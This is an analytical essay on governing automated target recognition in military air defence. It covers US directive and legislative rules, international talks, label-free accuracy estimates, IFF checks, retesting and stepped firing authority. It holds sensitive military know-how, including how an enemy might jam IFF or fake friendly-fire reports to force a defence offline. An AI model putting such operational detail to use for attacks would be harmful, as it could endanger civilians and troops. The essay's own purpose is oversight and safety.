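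The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing. Autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. A working group has supported these reviews since the directive's 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

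Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by intercepting fast or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the second category, so a new recogniser for air defence could reach the field without senior review, although it would still need testing and legal approval. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons have been in service for decades and have to respond within seconds. It is also unclear whether senior review would have caught the faults of 2003, because testers were more likely than an under secretary to notice that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too wide.

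The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets. This would leave out the kind of work Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this extension a "big change" in an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

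The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December no reissued version appeared to be public, so the 2023 text probably still applied. Earlier in the year, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon AI memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The June order to update the directive suggests that the memo had not repealed it, but anyone drafting a rule would need to check the current text.

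Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to warn that a rapid update could compress testing or limit human judgement, and to ask how the Pentagon would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). Air defence is under similar pressure to move quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform the lengthy approval of counter-drone weapons. Slow approval also endangers troops, who go without a defence while they wait. There is a good case for speeding up approval by removing paperwork, but a poor one for doing so by removing test conditions.

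### British policy, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy uses different words for a similar idea. According to The Cove, a 2024 defence publication calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. These phrases would probably not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, in which a person considered the evidence, asked other units and approved the shot.

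Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those designed or used to attack people. A recogniser used outside the conditions it was tested in might well count as unpredictable. The Committee wants limits on all other autonomous weapons, including on their targets, area and duration of use, and wants humans to supervise them and be able to intervene. A commander could apply these limits directly. For example, automatic fire at ballistic missiles for one hour in airspace closed to aircraft would be much easier to justify than the same mode left on for a month over a busy air route.

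States have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group's draft text combines prohibitions with regulations, a structure that Human Rights Watch welcomed in September in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October a Peruvian diplomat proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft treaty protocol by the end. Seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

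The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports only minimal agreement. The parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. For now, no treaty sets rules specifically for automated target recognition.

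### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and other organisations. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission cannot pass or amend bills, and no proposal seems to have come directly from the hearing.

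Congress was already considering the more concrete proposals. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. As Liang describes it, covered systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would test them in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which makes the promise of better testing hard to believe. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

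ARI, an American policy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude time-critical defensive systems, probably including Patriot and Aegis. Where the rule did apply, five seconds would give little protection, since the operator who shot down Flight 752 took 43 seconds to fire after classifying it. ARI's other main proposal is better because it would give legal reviewers the facts they need. Before winning a contract, a company would have to document its training data, tests, known failures and appropriate uses.

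### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a system is in the field, nobody immediately knows which of its answers are right. The simplest estimate uses its own confidence. For N objects, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\max_k p_{ik}\right)$$

where p_ik is the score of class k for object i. If the top scores average 0.95, the estimated error rate is 5%. This fails in exactly the conditions that matter, because networks tend to remain confident when the data change.

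Another method uses a threshold set on labelled data to estimate the error rate in the field. If a classifier got 5% of its test answers wrong, engineers find the score below which 5% of all its test answers fell, say 0.62. If 12% of scores in the field fall below 0.62, they estimate an error rate of 12%. This works better when the scores are all somewhat too high. Zang and colleagues point out that it still assumes the same relation between score and error in the field as in the test data. Engineers can also train a second detector and count how often the two disagree, but detectors trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which don't produce disagreements.

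Zang and colleagues propose a method that compares the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. In a simplified version, the software assigns a class to every object so that the overall shares match those in training. Among the assignments that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total, calculated by adding up 1 minus the score of the assigned class for each object. On recordings of radar echoes from the sea, the method consistently gave better estimates than the alternatives.

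A detector's confidence scores can be badly wrong if the mix of objects it sees differs from the mix in its training data. In a hypothetical example, half the training objects were missiles and half were aircraft, and the detector labels 100 new tracks, each with a top score of 0.95.

| What is really there | The detector's labels | True error | Estimate from confidence | Estimate from matching |
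|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 missiles, 50 aircraft | 90 missiles, 10 aircraft; 40 aircraft mislabelled | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| 90 missiles, 10 aircraft | 90 missiles, 10 aircraft; all correct | 0% | 5% | 41% |
| 50 missiles, 50 aircraft | 50 of each; 25 of each mislabelled | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The detector produces the same output in the first two rows, but in one it is misclassifying friendly jets as missiles and in the other it is correctly detecting a large attack. No calculation on the output alone can distinguish the two cases. Zang and colleagues note that unlabelled data generally don't determine a detector's true performance without further assumptions.

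To check the system's classifications, a unit needs some aircraft whose identity it already knows, and friendly traffic can supply them with little effort. Flight plans and voice contact identify most aircraft near a base. The software can classify these aircraft in the background, without using their IFF replies, and count how many it labels as hostile. If 3,000 independent passes by known friendly aircraft produce no hostile classifications, the false-hostile rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. The count leaves out missed threats, and it may leave out the lost or silent friendly aircraft that the system is most likely to misclassify.

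Label-free measures are still useful as alarms. If a system normally abstains on 5% of tracks, it would abstain on nine or more of 60 independent tracks by chance about 0.3% of the time. Hourly checks would give a false alarm roughly once every two weeks, which a unit could tolerate if it responds to alarms by looking for a cause.

### Checking IFF and data links

Before interpreting a missing IFF reply, a crew has to know that its own equipment is working. The most direct check is to query a test transponder whose reply is already known. A battery could set one up at a surveyed position and query it every few minutes. This would check the interrogator, and moving the transponder occasionally would also check whether replies appear in the right place.

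A ship can run a wider check by querying friendly aircraft whose positions it knows from its data link. Suppose 98% of them normally reply and the ship queries ten. Two or more would fail to reply by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so if that happens, the software should warn the crew that IFF may have failed. However, the check depends on the data link, and on the Gettysburg both the data link and IFF had faults. In that case, officers would need to call the aircraft by voice or get another ship's list of who is still airborne.

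A quiet data link can mean that no friends are nearby or that the link is down. Crews can tell which if units exchange regular test messages and the display shows how long ago the last one arrived. The display should also show the age of each aircraft's last IFF reply, since an old reply can look current. Crews should also check the display against an object whose position is known. At Tehran, checking it against an airliner leaving on a published route could have exposed a heading error of 105 degrees.

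### Logs and near misses

Fogarty could correct what the Vincennes's crew remembered because the ship had recorded its tracks. For a learned classifier, a log needs to include the sensor data, the exact software version, the raw and corrected scores, the state of IFF and the data links, what the operator saw and what the operator did. It is hard to provide the "logic" of target selection that the Senate draft demands when the system is a neural network, but engineers can rerun the same version on the same data and test which changes alter the output.

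Someone outside the unit must also be able to read the log. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for records that support independent review as well as internal record-keeping. Canada's dispute with Iran over the launcher that hit Flight 752 remains unresolved for lack of independent access to such records.

Shootdowns are too rare to show whether a system is getting safer. If events are independent, the relative uncertainty is about 71% for a count of two shootdowns and about 16% for a count of 40 near misses. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might have helped in the 1990s, when the Army had only anecdotes about Patriot's close calls with friendly aircraft.

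Crews who fear punishment will report little. Civil aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, that gives pilots some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A military version could do the same for crews, and software could add unreported cases by flagging every known friend that it had labelled hostile. This automatic count would measure change over time better than voluntary reports, which may rise only because people have become more willing to make them.

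### Retesting after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a software change to see whether safety features still work. It also calls for further tests of any new operating state, such as a new firing mode. These requirements suit programmed software, but a retrained network can have the same modes as before and produce different outputs in all of them, so testers also have to compare its outputs with those from before retraining.

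An update can reduce the total number of errors and still introduce dangerous new ones. Suppose the old version made 500 errors on 10,000 recorded tracks and the new one makes 400. The update may have corrected 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If the new errors are friendly jets labelled as missiles, the commander should reject the update. Testers should therefore list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They also need some fresh data, because developers who keep seeing the same test set will gradually fit the software to it.

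Retraining a system in the field can make it less accurate. Zang and colleagues warn that unnecessary updates can accumulate errors when the new training labels are wrong. If a system labels returning jets as missiles and engineers train it on those labels, the training will reinforce the mistake.

No retesting rule would work if suppliers could change a system without notice. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A new region, radar or enemy tactic can also make old test results irrelevant, even if the software is unchanged. In an emergency, a commander could use a retrained version to suggest where people should look, and keep the tested version for decisions to fire.

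### An illustration of stepped authority

Commanders can restrict a system without switching it off. The following hypothetical scheme is for a battery that uses a learned classifier to defend an air base against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft.

| State | Who may authorise fire | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| Full function | The battery's tactical director, after checking one source that the classifier did not use. Automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, in a zone closed to aircraft | Nothing to restore |
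| Failed IFF link | The sector commander, who can see other units' IFF replies. Automatic fire continues in the closed zone if it does not depend on IFF | A technician finds the fault, and known friends give 20 correct replies in a row |
| Unfamiliar sensor condition | The sector commander, on evidence other than the classifier's label, which the software hides. No automatic fire | The condition ends, or the system classifies 300 known friends in it without a false hostile; the second route restores only the label |
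| Suspected friendly fire | Nobody at the battery. The area air defence commander may approve single shots at ballistic missiles that a separate sensor confirms | An officer from outside the battery accounts for all friendly aircraft, reviews the log and finds the cause |

Twenty replies are needed because the Gettysburg's faults were intermittent. An IFF set that loses 30% of replies would pass three checks in a row about a third of the time, but 20 in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. A test on 300 known friends can support a false hostile rate below about 1%, which is still far too high for automatic fire when friends greatly outnumber enemies, so the label returns only as advice. At 40 friendly tracks an hour, collecting all 300 would take seven and a half hours.

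The software should lower the system's authority automatically, because a crew that does not know its IFF has failed cannot be relied on to ask for stricter rules. Only a named person should be able to raise that authority. Anyone who suspects friendly fire should be able to trigger the last state immediately, without proof. If several faults occur together, the strictest state applies.

If a battery loses contact with the sector commander, it should hold fire on anything that could be an aircraft, and the crew can turn off the radar and take shelter. Automatic fire can continue in the closed zone if the equipment it depends on is working. Planners have to make that zone large enough to contain the interceptor's whole flight, because the Patriots that killed White were probably launched at something else.

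The main weakness of such a scheme is its complexity. It has four states, and near Karbala a director forgot or did not know about a single mode setting. The display should therefore show the current state and the name of the person who may authorise fire, and the launcher should reject commands from anyone else.

### Withdrawing a defence under attack

Switching off a faulty defence protects friends and exposes the people it was defending. Counting only deaths, withdrawal over a given period saves lives if

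$$fF > mqL$$

where f is the expected number of aircraft shot down by mistake, F is the average number of people killed in each, m is the number of missiles expected, q is the share that the system would stop, and L is the average number of deaths that each of those missiles would cause.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriots killed three airmen in two aircraft and engaged nine missiles. If q was close to 1, withdrawing every Patriot for the whole campaign would have saved lives only if the missiles would have killed fewer than one person for every three that landed. A single Scud killed 28 soldiers in 1991, so a complete withdrawal would very probably have caused more deaths than it prevented. Withdrawal is more likely to save lives where airliners fly. If one of the two aircraft had been carrying 176 people, as Flight 752 was, the break-even point would have been about 20 deaths per missile.

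Timing matters as much as the totals. Nine missiles in 30 days is an average of one every 80 hours, so a six-hour withdrawal at a random time had about a 7% chance of coinciding with a missile anywhere in the theatre. The chance was much lower for a single battery. Commanders can therefore switch off a suspect system quickly in quiet hours and investigate it at little risk. The risk is too high during a raid, but that is also when crews are most likely to mistake a returning jet for part of the attack.

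Sometimes it is better to keep friendly and civilian aircraft away from an air defence system than to withdraw the system. Commanders can send returning aircraft to another base, delay a strike or close the airspace to airliners for an hour. This uses fuel and time and may mean missing a target, but it keeps the aircraft out of the interceptors' reach. It also works when nobody yet knows what is wrong with the software.

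An enemy who learns the rules for withdrawing a system may try to trigger a withdrawal by jamming IFF or faking a report of friendly fire. The enemy gains less if commanders restrict the system instead of withdrawing it fully, or if a neighbouring battery with different software can cover its sector, since one fault is less likely to disable both. Commanders need to arrange that cover in advance. ARI notes that military operations come to depend on systems once they are in the field, which makes later restrictions harder to impose. Before approving a system, officials could ask which unit would cover its sector if they had to switch it off for a day.
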